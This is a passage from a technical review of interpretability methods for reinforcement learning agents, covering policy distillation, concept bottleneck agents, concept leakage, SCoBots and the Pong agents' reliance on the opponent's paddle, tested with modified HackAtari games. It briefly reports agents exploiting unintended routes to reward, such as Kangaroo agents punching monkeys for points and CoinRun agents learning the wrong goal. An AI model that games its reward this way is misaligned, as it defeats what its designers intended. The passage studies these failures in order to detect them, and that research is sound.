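Policy distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate a trained agent, the teacher. It began as a way to make networks smaller. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) copied deep Q-networks for Atari games into much smaller networks that still played at the teachers' level. They also trained one student on several games at once, and it outperformed the single-game teachers.

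Bekkemoen and Langseth (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation*, use distillation for explanation, with a student based on concepts. In its general form, this kind of distillation starts by running the teacher and recording its action probabilities in each state. The researcher then computes the concept values c(s) for those states and fits a readable model, such as a short set of rules or a linear model, that predicts the teacher's probabilities from the concepts alone. A common choice is to minimise

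$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_n)\, \Vert\, \hat\pi(\cdot \mid c(s_n))\big)$$

where π is the teacher and π̂ the student. Matching the probabilities and not just the chosen action also teaches the student which decisions were close.

The fidelity of the student is how often it chooses the same action as the teacher:

$$F_d = \Pr_{s \sim d}\big[\arg\max_a \pi(a \mid s) = \arg\max_a \hat\pi(a \mid c(s))\big]$$

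The letter d stands for the distribution of states on which the researcher measures the agreement, and a fidelity figure means little without it.

Fidelity also gives evidence about whether the concepts are sufficient. A student must choose the same action in all states with the same concept values, so even a perfect one can't exceed

$$F_{max} = \sum_c P(c)\, \max_a P(a \mid c)$$

Suppose the DoorKey teacher faces a locked door in 100 recorded states. In 70 it has the key and toggles the door, and in 30 it has no key and turns away. A student given only the concept "the door is locked" can match the teacher's action in at most 70 states. If "holds the key" is added, it can match all 100. If fidelity stays low no matter how flexible the student is, the concepts are probably missing something the teacher's actions depend on. High fidelity suggests the concepts contain nearly everything the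 action depends on in the states tested, provided each concept value carries only the information its name describes.

### Agreement on most states

A student can have high fidelity and still fail completely. For example, a teacher might finish a level in 20 steps, one of which toggles the door. A student that copies every action except the toggle agrees with the teacher in 95% of these states, but it never gets through the door and earns no reward.

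Small errors also add up over an episode. If a student disagrees with the teacher in 2% of states, and the disagreements are independent, it has a 67% chance of getting through 20 steps without a disagreement and a 13% chance of getting through 100. A disagreement may be harmless, but it may also lead the student to a state that the teacher never visited, so the training data has no example of what to do there. In 2011, Stéphane Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, which lets the student play, records what the teacher would have done in the states the student reaches, and trains the student again with these examples added. Fidelity measured on the student's own states is therefore a harder and more informative test than fidelity on the teacher's.

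A student's reward doesn't measure its fidelity to the teacher. *Hierarchical Support Vector State Partitioning For Distilling Black Box Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) reports a readable student whose average return was 2.8% higher than its teacher's. The higher return is useful to anyone who wants to use the student, but it suggests that the student doesn't copy the teacher exactly, because an exact copy would have the same return on average. A student can also match its teacher's return while acting differently. In DoorKey, for example, an agent that has to turn round can turn left twice or right twice for the same reward.

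A student can match its teacher on every recorded state and still act for different reasons. If the teacher always fetches the key before it approaches the door, a student with the rule "toggle when facing a locked door" will match it there every time, even though the teacher may also be checking for the key. To find out, the researcher has to place both agents at the door without the key. If the teacher turns away and the student keeps toggling, the student's rule does not correctly describe the teacher's policy.

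### Sensitivity, correspondence and imitation

TCAV measures how sensitive an output is to a direction in the network's activations, neuron descriptions measure how closely a neuron matches a formula, and distillation measures how well a readable model imitates the agent's actions. The three methods can produce different explanations of the same agent.

For the DoorKey agent that stores the door's colour but doesn't act on it, TCAV could give "the door is red" a score of 1 if the derivative is positive in every state, however small, because the score ignores the derivative's size. A neuron could match "the door is red" with a Jaccard similarity of 0.95 even if other neurons cancel its effect on the output. Distillation handles this case best, because if a student without the colour already agrees with the teacher everywhere, adding the colour can't improve its fidelity, which shows that the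 concept isn't needed to predict the action.

Distillation is less useful for locating a fault inside the network. A student may correctly predict that the agent will fail to toggle in some levels, but it contains none of the agent's activations, so it can't show whether the agent failed to recognise the key or recognised it and chose the wrong action. A concept vector or a neuron description at least gives the researcher a direction or a neuron in the agent's network to edit.

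Like probes, all three methods have trouble distinguishing concepts that always occur together in the recorded states, and more recordings of the same policy won't help. The researcher has to create states in which only one of the concepts is true, or change one of them inside the network.

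## Agents whose actions must pass through named concepts

A concept layer gives each concept a fixed, labelled place. The policy is f(g(s)), so f receives only the values that the concept predictor g returns. In an ordinary network, a researcher who wants to change one concept has to find its representation first, and can't be sure that the edit won't affect anything else.

In the DoorKey agent, f chooses actions using only the twelve concept values that g computes from the picture of the grid. If the agent walks into the locked door, a person can check whether g returned "door open". If so, g misread the picture; otherwise, f chose the wrong action from correct information. A distilled copy can't separate these two faults. The person can also overwrite a wrong concept value, and the agent will act on the corrected one.

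These benefits depend on each value carrying only the information that its name describes, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that.

### Training the layer together with the policy

The simplest method adds a penalty for wrong concept values to the usual reinforcement learning loss:

$$L(\theta) = L^{RL}(\theta) + \lambda_C\, L^{C}(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights in f and g. The concept loss is the squared error for numerical concepts and the cross-entropy for categories. The coefficient λ_C sets how heavily training penalizes wrong concepts relative to lower reward. If it is zero, the values still have names, but nothing in training makes them match the concepts they are named after.

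In 2023, Renos Zabounidis and colleagues trained agents whose actions must pass through named concepts in multi-agent settings, and called them Concept Policy Models. The method needs the true concept values for every state the agent encounters during training.

Concept Policy Models can also have a residual channel, a set of unnamed values r(s) that reaches f alongside the concepts:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = f\big(a \mid g(s),\, r(s)\big)$$

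The unnamed channel r(s) helps when the list of concepts leaves out something the agent needs. But it lets two states with the same concept values lead to different actions for a reason no concept names. Corrections may also stop working, because f can read the door's state from r(s) and ignore the corrected value. This happened in a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed values (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*). With ordinary training, correcting the concepts didn't improve the classifier's accuracy.

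A concept layer can sit in a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will change, instead of in the policy. Balloch (2024) uses this design in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*. On robot tasks, the model recognised concepts such as "the mug is in the microwave" with a mean accuracy of 91.9%, though this figure is hard to judge without a baseline. Another design, SCoBots, chains several concept layers so that relations between objects have names too.

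### Learning the concepts from a few hundred labels

A simulator can supply millions of concept labels automatically, but a person would need about 2,800 hours to label a million states at ten seconds each. Ye and colleagues designed LICORICE to learn from a few hundred or a few thousand labelled states by alternating between training g and training f.

In DoorKey, the budget is 300 labels, split over two rounds. In each round, the agent plays with its current policy and keeps each state with 10% probability, which avoids long runs of near-identical frames. It continues until it has 1,500 unlabelled states, which takes about 15,000 steps.

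The method then chooses 150 of the 1,500 states to label, at most 20 at a time. Before each batch, it trains five separate concept predictors on the labels collected so far and selects the states on which they disagree most. For a concept with categories, the disagreement is the share of predictors that differ from the most common answer:

$$\alpha(s) = 1 - \max_{c} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\tilde g_i(s) = c\big]$$

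If three of the five predictors return "open" and two return "closed", α is 0.4. If all five agree, α is 0, and another label for that state would probably do little to improve the predictors. For numerical concepts, the method uses the variance of the five predictions.

After the last batch, g continues training on all the labels. The method then freezes g and trains f with PPO, an actor-critic algorithm. The improved policy reaches new states, and the next round collects labels for them.

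For the Atari games Boxing and Pong, Ye and colleagues found that f could fail to move past what it had learned in early rounds of training. They therefore train a new f from scratch at the end, with a penalty for straying too far from the previous policy. Without this penalty, the new policy might visit states that g was not trained on.

### Rewards and concept errors

The table compares the number of labels used with the number used by a single-agent version of Concept Policy Models. It gives rewards as a share of the reward earned by an agent trained on the true concept values. The last two columns show results when OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the labels from screenshots.

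| Task | Labels | Labels without a limit | Reward | Concept error | Reward (GPT-4o) | Concept error (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 500 | 4 million | 100% | 0.02 | 6% | 0.25 |
| DoorKey | 300 | 4 million | 99% | 5% | 83% | 31% |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 1 million | 99% | 0% | 88% | 13% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 15 million | 100% | 5% | 22% | 98% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 10 million | 100% | 24% | 13% | 71% |

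Concept error is the mean squared error for pole balancing and the share of wrong values for the other tasks. With unlimited labels, the agents earned 97% to 100% of the reward and made almost no concept errors, so the main drawback of using fewer labels was the higher error in Pong.

LICORICE made the biggest difference in pole balancing, where the best of three simpler ways to use 500 labels reached only 36% of the reward. The number of labels also mattered there, as the agent reached 28% with 300 labels in a single round and 77% with 400 labels in three rounds.

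An agent can earn a high reward even when many of its concept values are wrong. In Pong, an agent that used all its labels on the first 5,000 states it saw earned 98% of the reward, although 54% of its concept values were wrong. Many of these errors were probably harmless, because Pong's concepts have between 88 and 704 possible values and near misses count as wrong. That explanation works less well for the DoorKey agent with GPT-4o's labels, which earned 83% of the reward with 31% of its values wrong. Because f learns from the values that g returns, it can adapt to consistent mistakes. A person who takes those values literally would then misunderstand the agent.

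Low concept error doesn't guarantee good play either. In DynamicObstacles, where the agent has to avoid two moving balls, labelling only the first states gave a concept error of 1% but an average reward of 79%, with a standard deviation of 44 points over five runs. Four successful runs and one that earned nothing would produce these numbers. An agent can earn nothing by standing still, and the concepts in the few situations it then encounters are easy to predict.

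### Labels from a vision-language model

GPT-4o's accuracy depended on the kind of concept. In pole balancing, it estimated the cart's position and the pole's angle well (squared error 0.01), but not the cart's velocity (0.31) or the pole's angular velocity (0.63). Estimating velocities requires comparing several frames and knowing the game's physical units. In Boxing, its estimates of the players' positions were usually off by more than five pixels.

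GPT-4o also made mistakes on concepts that look simple. In DoorKey, it was wrong about whether the door was open in 38% of the test images, when guessing would have been wrong in about half. The trained agent's concept error was close to GPT-4o's in DoorKey and DynamicObstacles, so the agent's errors mostly came from its labels. Adding more labels didn't always help, because the extra labels added errors too.

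OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since, so these error rates are a poor guide to what automatic labelling can do now, especially for reading a small grid. The agent would still depend on its labels with any labelling model.

### Correcting concepts during play

To test whether corrections help, Ye and colleagues corrupted the output of g. In pole balancing, they added random noise to each value. In three tasks with discrete concepts, they changed each value with 20% probability, which in DoorKey leaves all twelve values intact in only about 7% of states. They then set one concept at a time to its true value and ranked the concepts by how much this improved the reward. Finally, they corrected the concepts cumulatively in that order.

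The corruption lowered the reward considerably, and the reward recovered as more concepts were corrected. This is good evidence that the agents use the concepts.

This result is weaker evidence that a person could improve a working agent. The errors were random and f had never trained with them, so each correction brought f's inputs closer to those it had trained on. But f has had the chance to adapt to the errors that g makes by itself, so correcting one of those may give f inputs unlike any it saw in training. The true values also came from the simulator, whereas a person would notice and correct only some of the mistakes.

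### A "door open" value that also encodes the key's position

Leakage occurs when a concept's value carries information that the concept's name doesn't cover. It can happen when g returns a soft value, such as a probability, and f receives that number instead of a yes or no.

Suppose a DoorKey agent's only concept is "door open". The agent starts between two places where the key can be. The agent has to turn towards the key if the door is closed, and should move forward if the door is open.

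| Situation | Share of states | Value of "door open" | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door closed, key on the left | 25% | 0.1 | Turn left |
| Door closed, key on the right | 25% | 0.3 | Turn right |
| Door open | 50% | 0.9 | Move forward |

The value rounds to the correct yes or no in every state, so the concept error is zero. The agent also acts perfectly, because f has learned to turn left at 0.1 and right at 0.3. A person would probably read 0.3 as slight doubt about the door, but it means that the key is on the right.

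If this person sees that the door is closed and corrects 0.3 to 0, the agent turns left, away from the key, so an accurate correction makes the action worse.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure leakage as the information that the predicted concepts ĉ give about the right answer y when the true concepts c are already known:

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

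H is the entropy, the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the example, y is the best action. Knowing that the door is closed still leaves a choice between left and right, which is one bit of uncertainty. The door is closed in half the states, so H(y | c) is 0.5 bits. The soft value removes all this uncertainty, so H(y | ĉ, c) is 0 and the leakage is 0.5 bits.

To estimate leakage, a researcher trains one classifier to predict y from c and another to predict it from both c and ĉ, then compares their performance. Makonnen and colleagues tested this mainly on artificial data with a known amount of leakage. The estimates mostly followed the true amount, but they depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative even though the true amount can't be.

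For an agent, y has to be the best action, not the one the agent took. If g misread the door at random, the agent's actions would vary between states with the same true concepts, and the formula would count these mistakes as leakage.

### What encourages leakage

Most of the evidence on leakage comes from classifiers, mainly of images, so applying it to agents is an inference. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can have leakage even when its usual scores are perfect. The researchers trained two classifiers on pictures of simple shapes, with different weights on the concept loss. Both had perfect scores for concepts and for the final answer. When the researchers replaced all predicted concepts with the true ones, the classifier with the higher weight kept its perfect score, but the other's accuracy fell by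 67 percentage points.

Their own measures compare how much information the predicted and the true concepts give about the answer, and separately how much they give about each other. On eight datasets, extra information about the answer correlated with the accuracy lost through corrections, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84. They point out that poor results after corrections always indicate leakage, but good results don't rule it out. The recovery in Ye and colleagues' test therefore can't show that their agents are free of leakage.

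Parisini and colleagues identify several causes of leakage. One is a low weight on the concept loss, though raising the weight never removed the leakage completely. Leakage also increased when the concept values could hold more information than the labels, when f was too simple for the task, and when the list of concepts was incomplete. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

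Some of these causes are weaker in Ye and colleagues' agents. Their g learns only from concept labels, so training for reward never adds extra information to its outputs, as it can in joint training. For discrete concepts, f receives only the most likely value and not its probability, which would hide the difference between 0.1 and 0.3 in the door example. The concept lists also seem complete enough, since no other agents earned more reward than those trained on the true concept values.

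Leakage could still occur. In pole balancing, f receives continuous values, and in Pong, a discrete concept with 704 possible values can carry more than nine bits. The mistakes g makes may also depend on things that no concept names. For instance, if g misreads the door more often when the key is beside it, the mistake gives f information about the key.

### Forcing the values to carry less

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual design is flawed because each value is trained to predict its concept with no penalty for encoding other information. In the worst case, a value could encode the entire input and still predict its concept perfectly.

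One of their experiments comes close to this. Classifiers had to name an object's shape from pictures, with its other properties, such as colour and size, as the concepts. Shape is hard to predict from these concepts, and two variants of the concept bottleneck model that pass on only yes-or-no values were right about 30% of the time, while a standard one was right 100% of the time. The standard model also predicted every concept perfectly, so the usual scores didn't reveal that its answers relied on information outside the concepts.

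Their remedy adds a penalty for the difference between each concept value and a target that depends only on the true concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 when the concept is true and −3 when it is false. In the door example, the penalty would pull the values for both closed-door states towards the same target, so the values would no longer give f the key's position.

With the strongest penalty, the extra information they measured in the shape task disappeared, and accuracy fell to 30%. They argue that this drop isn't a fault, because it reveals how much the model had relied on unnamed information. This is reasonable for someone checking a list of concepts, but for an agent, the equivalent could be a policy that can't find the key. Its designer would have to add the missing concept before anyone could use the policy.

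The results were less extreme on photographs of birds. The strongest penalty reduced the measured leakage by about a third, but accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. A medium penalty removed about a quarter of the leakage with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Can leakage be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga, who helped develop a design that deliberately lets concept values carry extra information, objects to treating all leakage as a defect. He argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage loses accuracy. He calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the concepts leave out and each concept's own information stays in the part of the model that a correction changes.

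To encourage this, he adds a loss for the model's answers when all its concepts have their true values c:

$$L_{int} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_y\big(f(c,\, r(x)),\, y\big)\big]$$

Here x is the input, r(x) is the residual channel and L_y is the ordinary loss for the answer y. The model has to learn to combine true concept values with the information in r(x), so a person's corrections no longer give f inputs unlike those it was trained on.

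With this loss, corrections did improve the bird classifier with 22 concepts and 500 unnamed values. The classifier was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage, and the two models predicted the concepts about equally well. For each bird species, about four of the five values with the largest weights were the same in both models. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the two use concepts in similar ways, and asks why only one of them should count as interpretable.

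Comparing the weights doesn't settle this, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The gain of 26 percentage points must also come from information that the 22 concepts don't describe. He accepts that the concepts only partly explain such a model, and argues that a partial explanation is still useful. It is, but a person needs to know when an explanation is partial. If an agent with a residual channel turns right at a closed door, a person can't tell from its concept values whether they or the unnamed values determined the turn.

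### Correcting some concepts and leaving others

People rarely correct every concept. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when people correct only a few. The paper, which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, qualifies his earlier argument. It proves that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm even when the model meets one of his two conditions exactly and the other as closely as one likes.

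For example, suppose g misreads the door in 10% of states, at random, and an unnamed value r is 1 in exactly those states. The agent can act perfectly if f reverses the reading of the door whenever r is 1. If a person corrects a misreading, r is still 1, so f reverses the correct value and the agent makes a mistake. Correcting every misreading would raise the agent's error rate from 0% to 10%. This case meets both conditions, because the true state of the door determines the right action and f needs the door's concept value to find it.

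Training with L_int would discourage this rule, because f would also practise with true values. But L_int covers only the case in which all concepts are correct. For partial corrections, Verghese and colleagues add a loss that compares the model before and after one more correction:

$$L_{mono} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\ \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\big)\big]$$

ℓ_S is the loss after correcting the set of concepts S, and i is the next concept to correct. The penalty is zero if the new correction helps or changes nothing.

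A test on bird photographs used 80 different lists of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With L_int alone, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average loss, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss at some point rose above its value before any correction. Adding the new penalty lowered this share to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%.

These percentages overstate the problem because even the smallest increase counts as harm. The largest increase along the way averaged 0.0054 with L_int alone and 0.0004 with both losses, while correcting every concept in a model trained without either loss raised the average loss by 0.0198. Harm was more common when the concept list left out more of what the task required, which fits the earlier findings on leakage.

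For an agent, the equivalent test would be to correct random subsets of concepts and compare returns over whole episodes, because changing an action also changes which states g receives next.

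## What Pong agents rely on: three explanations compared

Researchers have made saliency maps of Pong agents, built a concept-based agent for the game, and probed networks for the positions of its objects. They have also changed the game to test what the agents rely on, so Pong allows a direct comparison of the three kinds of explanation.

The agent controls the right paddle, and the game's built-in opponent controls the left one. Both paddles move only up and down. A player scores when the ball gets past the other paddle, and the first to 21 points wins. The agent's score is its points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21, and random play averages about −20.7. The obvious explanation for a strong agent's play is that it watches the ball and moves its paddle to meet it.

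### An agent built from objects and relations

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. These agents have two concept layers. The first lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as type, size, colour, and current and previous position. The second computes relations between them, using fixed functions that people wrote in advance. The policy is

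$$\pi(s) = \rho(\mu(\omega(s)))$$

where ω finds the objects, μ computes the relations and ρ chooses the action. Suppose the agent's paddle is 100 pixels from the top of the screen, and the ball has moved from 116 to 120. Then μ can return a vertical distance of 20 pixels and a downward speed of 4 pixels per step.

Only ρ learns from rewards. It starts as a neural network with two layers of 64 units, which the researchers train with PPO and then distil into a decision tree with the VIPER algorithm. Each branching point in the tree compares one concept value with a threshold. In the skiing game, for instance, one path leads to "right" because the horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. This path is the computation behind the action only if the tree plays the game instead of the network.

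The named relations matter more to the tree than to the network, because a network can subtract one position from another, while a tree that compares single values with thresholds needs many comparisons to approximate a distance. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees' scores fell in six of nine games, while the networks' scores fell noticeably in only one.

People can guide a SCoBot by removing concepts before training or by using concepts to define extra rewards. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but punching monkeys on the lowest floor earns more points. Ordinary agents learned to punch monkeys. A SCoBot given an extra reward for moving towards the joey completed the level.

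### Scores on nine games

The researchers trained SCoBots and ordinary deep agents for 20 million frames each. The ordinary agents received only pixels. The table gives average scores over three training runs.

| Game | SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Deep agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 161 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 | 4 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
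| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots do at least as well as deep agents in every game. The guided agent's result in Boxing doesn't fit that conclusion, and its gains in Kangaroo and Skiing came with extra rewards that the deep agents didn't receive.

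The deep agents were also weak baselines in some games. The researchers' own deep agent scored 13,297 in Kangaroo, instead of 790, on an older version of the Atari environments with different settings. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, trained PPO agents on the newer version for 200 million frames, which scored 13,525. The table therefore shows that SCoBots can compete with deep agents after short training, but gives little evidence of how they would compare after longer training.

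SCoBots also had the advantage of not having to recognise objects in the picture, because a tool called OCAtari read nearly perfect object positions from the game's memory. To imitate a less reliable detector, the researchers removed objects 5% of the time and added random errors to the positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Agents trained this way did about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. However, this test used the neural network version, and small position errors could affect a decision tree differently because they can push a value across a threshold.

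A list of objects is also not enough for some games. Delfosse and colleagues give the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent has to find its way through a maze.

### A sensible map and a surprising tree

Saliency maps of the deep Pong agents highlighted the ball and both paddles. This seemed reasonable, since a good player has to watch the ball, know where its own paddle is and aim past the opponent.

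In the state that Delfosse and colleagues show, however, the path through the unguided SCoBot's decision tree depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and little on the ball. This led them to look more closely at the opponent, and they found that its paddle follows the ball up and down.

A random agent played for 100,000 frames, with positions recorded every ten frames. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a Pearson correlation of 99.6%, so an agent can learn where to move from the opponent's paddle almost as well as from the ball.

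For example, suppose the agent's paddle is at 100, the ball at 120 and the opponent's paddle at 118. The rules "move down if the ball is more than 10 pixels lower" and "move down if the opponent's paddle is more than 10 pixels lower" both move the agent's paddle down. If the opponent's paddle stayed at 60 instead, only the first rule would move the agent's paddle down to meet the ball.

The researchers suggest that agents rely more on the opponent's paddle than on the ball because the ball flickers on the screen. This could explain the deep agents' behaviour, but it's less clear why flicker would affect a SCoBot that gets object positions from the game's memory.

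"Shortcut" describes the Pong agents' problem better than "goal misalignment", although researchers have used both terms. The agents learned to win points, as intended, but relied on a cue that works only while the opponent follows the ball. In CoinRun, agents learned a different goal from the intended one. They were trained with a coin at the end of every level, and they kept going to the end when the coin was elsewhere.

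The tree was a good reason to suspect that the deep agents used the same shortcut, but it couldn't show that they did, because it came from a separate agent with different inputs. Even for the SCoBot, one path through the tree explains only one decision.

### Hiding the opponent and holding it still

Delfosse and colleagues tested this suspicion on modified versions of Pong from *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of altered Atari games. In one version, the opponent is invisible but keeps playing. Without further training, both the SCoBots and the deep agents dropped to about the level of random play.

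The researchers say this casts doubt on how faithful and how detailed saliency maps are. The criticism about detail is fairer, because the maps highlighted the opponent's paddle and the agents did depend on it. The mistake was to assume that the agents used the paddle for aiming.

However, an agent might play badly without a visible opponent because it has never seen such a screen. A second version, called "lazy enemy", avoids this problem by keeping all the objects visible. Whenever the ball moves towards the agent, the opponent's paddle stays still until the agent returns the ball. The ball still shows the agent where to go, and the game should even be easier, because the opponent starts moving later.

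Blüml and colleagues ran this test on six kinds of deep agents, all trained on normal Pong:

| Agent | Normal opponent | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six went from winning to losing heavily. The PPO agent had trained for ten times as many frames as the agents in the earlier study, so longer training doesn't necessarily remove the shortcut.

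IMPALA, an actor-critic method that gathers experience from many copies of the game at once, mostly kept its score. The 95% confidence intervals for its two scores overlap (7 to 11 and 1 to 10). The researchers think IMPALA's learning algorithm may be responsible, but the agents differ in several ways, so the cause can't be identified from this comparison. The result shows that a deep agent can learn Pong from pixels without depending so heavily on the opponent's movement.

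These results are strong evidence that most of the agents used the opponent's paddle to position their own. But the scores don't show whether those agents ignored the ball completely, since an agent that used both cues could also fail when the two conflicted. Recording whether the agent's paddle moved towards the motionless opponent's height would test the tree's explanation more directly.

Delfosse and colleagues repaired the SCoBot by removing the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it. The retrained agent scored 17.5 in normal Pong, compared with 17.2 before, so it didn't need the opponent's position. It won points with steep shots that were hard for the opponent to return.

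The repaired agent could also play against the invisible opponent, but the opponent wasn't among its inputs, so hiding it made no difference. The agent's score in normal Pong is better evidence that the repair worked, because it shows that the agent had learned to use the ball instead.

An extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also produced agents that didn't rely on the opponent. With this reward, an agent at the start of training hit a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230. Removing the opponent from a deep agent's input would take more work, because it would mean erasing the opponent from every frame.

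### What a probe would find

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, made it possible to probe for object positions in 22 Atari games. They used commented versions of the games' code to find out what the console's 128 bytes of memory stand for, so they could label 308 variables without marking objects by hand. The six for Pong are the vertical positions of the two paddles, the ball's two coordinates and both players' scores.

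Their main method, ST-DIM, trains a network to distinguish pairs of consecutive frames from pairs further apart in time. The network receives no rewards and chooses no actions. The researchers then fitted a linear probe for each variable, using 35,000 frames for training and 10,000 for testing. No frame appeared in both sets.

On frames from a PPO agent's games of Pong, the probes on ST-DIM had an average F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.10 for probes on an untrained network and 0.87 for a network trained directly on the labels. ST-DIM had therefore learned to represent most of these variables in a form a linear probe can decode, although it had never played the game.

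They also probed the PPO agent itself. These probes scored only 0.09, slightly worse than those on the untrained network, even though the agent averaged 21 points in Pong, the maximum score. Across all 22 games, probes averaged 0.27 on the PPO agents and 0.38 on untrained networks.

The Pong agent may still have represented the ball and the paddles despite these results. Each probe had to choose the exact value out of 256, so being one pixel off counted as an error, whereas an agent may only need to know whether to move up or down. Anand and colleagues call the results preliminary. *Reasoning-Modulated Representations* (2021) later used records of how the same memory changes to help networks learn from the screen.

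Even perfect probe scores for both the ball and the opponent's paddle wouldn't have revealed the shortcut. Their heights are so closely correlated that a probe for one can score well by using information about the other. In the positions that Delfosse and colleagues recorded, a linear probe given only the opponent's height could predict the ball's height with an r² of about 0.99. A network that stored nothing about the ball could therefore appear to represent it well.

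Testing the probes with the lazy opponent would help, because the ball's height and the opponent's paddle height separate there. But if both remained decodable, researchers still wouldn't know which one the agent used to choose its action. The table compares two invented agents. The first follows the ball and uses the opponent's position only to aim, while the second follows the opponent's paddle and uses the ball only to time its shots.

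| Evidence | Follows the ball | Follows the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Ball and both paddles bright | Ball and both paddles bright |
| Probes | Both heights decodable | Both heights decodable |
| Decision tree, if the agent has one | Paths depend on the distance to the ball | Paths depend on the distance to the opponent's paddle |
| Lazy opponent | Keeps returning the ball | Misses many balls |

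Unlike the saliency map and the probes, the tree can distinguish these agents, but only if an agent uses the tree to choose its actions. Changing the opponent's behaviour works for any agent, but someone first has to suspect that the opponent matters.

### Easier versions of other games

Blüml and colleagues extended this kind of test to other Atari games. HackAtari now has more than 224 variations of over 33 games, most of them meant to make the game easier or keep it equally difficult. Nearly all the agents they tested did worse overall. When every car in Freeway was stopped, which should make crossing the road trivial, DQN's score fell from 27 to 0, while IMPALA's rose slightly from 33 to 35.

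About 130 people, at least eight for each of 15 games, were recruited online to check that the variations weren't simply harder. Each person practised the original game, played it for 15 minutes and then played the modified version for 15 minutes. People did better on the modified version in 13 games, including Pong. Some of the improvement may come from practice, because the modified version always came last.

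People did worse in the other two games, where the variations added police cars to Bank Heist and changed the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers count all 15 variations as simplifications, but they define a simplification as a change that doesn't lower people's performance, so these two don't qualify.

A lower score also doesn't identify the shortcut. The PPO agent's score in Kangaroo dropped from 13,525 to 0 when all danger was removed. This fits the earlier finding that agents earn their points by punching monkeys, because removing the danger removed the monkeys. But in Breakout, the same agent's score fell from 391 to 4 when the ball and paddle were turned red, and the score alone doesn't show whether the agent failed to recognise the ball, the paddle or both.

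The results also depend on the exact change made to the game. Beylier and colleagues found that their DQN agents played very badly when the bricks had new colours. In HackAtari, turning all the bricks red had no clear effect on DQN, which scored 144 with red bricks and 123 with the original ones. These agents saw the game in shades of grey, so the red bricks may have looked much like the originals. One harmless colour change therefore can't show that an agent ignores colour.

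SCoBots lost the least of all the agents, about 20% overall. Colour changes hardly affected the object-based agents, whose input doesn't include colour. But gameplay changes still caused large drops for them in most cases, so giving an agent named concepts doesn't ensure that it will rely on the right ones.

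## Concepts discovered in the agent instead of supplied by people

Delfosse and colleagues could find the Pong shortcut in a decision tree because the opponent's paddle was on the list of objects they had given the agent. Like that tree, probes, TCAV and concept layers cover only concepts that someone thought of in advance.

Evidence from chess networks suggests that lists of human-supplied concepts leave a lot out. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, human concepts such as control of the centre can be decoded with up to 85% accuracy from the early layers of a large chess network, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy from the deeper layers. The researchers interpret this as a drift towards "alien representations", though a low probe score late in a network can have other causes. Whatever the cause, probes for familiar concepts explain little of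 what the deeper layers do.

Researchers can also look for patterns in an agent's activations first and work out afterwards what they stand for. In 2020, *Understanding RL Vision* did this for an agent that plays CoinRun. It split the activations of a hidden layer into a few recurring features, recognisable as coins, enemies and obstacles. Editing the network so that it no longer responded to one kind of obstacle made the agent fail at that obstacle more often. McGrath and colleagues used a similar technique to find several interpretable factors in AlphaZero.

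A discovered pattern may match the agent's computation more closely than any concept people supply, but any name people give it is a guess until they test it.

### Finding a concept vector in AlphaZero's search

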